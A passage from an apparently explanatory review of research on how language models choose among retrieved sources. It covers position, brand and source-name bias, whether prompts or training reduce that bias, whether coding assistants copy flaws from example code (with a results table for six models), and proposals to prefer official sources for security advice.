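- **Relevance and familiarity.** Earlier experiments, which *Whose Facts Win?* summarises, found that models prefer passages that are more relevant to the question and passages that agree with what they already learned. A model trained on the old rule may therefore favour the page that repeats it.
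- **Position and brand.** *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that ChatGPT favours the sources placed first, and that brand names change its rankings in line with what the model has learned about those brands.
- **The name of the source.** Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search for items and choose one for a user. When the better item came from a source the model disfavoured, the model chose a worse item from a preferred source about two-thirds of the time.

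Telling a model to be careful has had mixed results. Song and colleagues reduced the preference for certain sources by using a prompt that countered the model's preconceptions, or by supplying missing information about the items. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which covers 12 models, reports preferences that persisted even when models were explicitly told to avoid them. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt said its source was right 0% of the time, which should have moved them away.

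*ConflictScore* (2026) describes a small trial, the test closest to popular misconceptions, in which a model rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before revising its answers to TruthfulQA. Its score barely rose, from 85.03 to 85.19. Training may work better than instructions. In *Whose Facts Win?*, further training of one small Gemma model, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept most of the model's original preference for better sources.

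### Reading flawed code

A coding assistant that searches the web may find an insecure example, such as the Node.js file server that programmers copied for fifteen years. The experiment with 200 functions mentioned earlier, from the December 2025 survey *SoK*, tested whether models repeat a flaw they have been shown. It used C and C++ functions covering 75 types of flaw. The researchers showed six models either the flawed or the corrected version of a function and asked for a new function in the same style that solved a different problem. A language model then judged whether the new function contained the original type of flaw.

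| Model | Flawed after corrected example | Flawed after vulnerable example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 | 45.5% | 48.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.5% | 50.5% |

The vulnerable examples raised the rate by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that models do not learn vulnerabilities from a single example and that corrected examples do not prevent them. Three other versions of the request gave similar results.

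The first conclusion is a little too strong. With 200 functions in each group, a difference for one model would have to reach about ten points to be significant, so the test could not rule out a smaller effect. All six models also moved in the same direction. The judge may have made any real difference look smaller, because models reviewing code often raise false alarms, and these could have occurred in both groups.

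Every model received either the corrected or the uncorrected version of the example code, so the experiment can't show whether the corrected code helped compared with no example.

The result is mildly reassuring about an assistant that reads flawed code while working on something else. It doesn't cover looking up an example to reuse it, which is more common. The main request included an instruction not to copy the logic, but a programmer who asks for a file server wants that logic. In the 2021 Copilot test, where the new code did nearly the same job as the vulnerable function beside it, almost every program had the flaw. The functions shown to the models also lacked the other content of a web page, such as a high vote count, a confident explanation or a comment warning that the code is unsafe. Nobody appears to have tested how those affect what a coding assistant copies.

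### Preferring official sources

The NYU team behind two of the earlier studies of security advice proposes that models prefer first-party documentation, government guidance and relevant academic research, and that they choose sources that fit the user's product, version and threat. The team reports no test of the proposal on its project page, and no one else appears to have published one for security advice.

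Each kind of source suits a different question. First-party documentation should help most with wrong menu steps, because the company that redesigned the menu is most likely to describe it correctly. It is unreliable on whether anyone needs the product. A VPN company's help pages are also first-party documentation, so a simple rule favouring such pages could bring back the advertising claims under a more trustworthy label. Government guidance avoids that problem but can be out of date, since a withdrawn guideline may stay online for years. Much of the research is behind paywalls.

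Better retrieval seems worth pursuing. In an experiment with DeepSeek models, Jin and colleagues found that a non-reasoning model with a good search tool did better than a reasoning model with a worse one. The questions were general, and one researcher's link to a search company could have biased the results.

Researchers could test the effect of search directly by asking one model the same security questions under four conditions: no search, ordinary search, ordinary search with an instruction to prefer official sources, and search limited to a list of vetted sites. Experts would score password rules, menu steps and product recommendations separately, because a restriction that helps with one could hurt another. Researchers could also change only the site name shown above the retrieved text, to find out whether the model responds to the source or to the writing.
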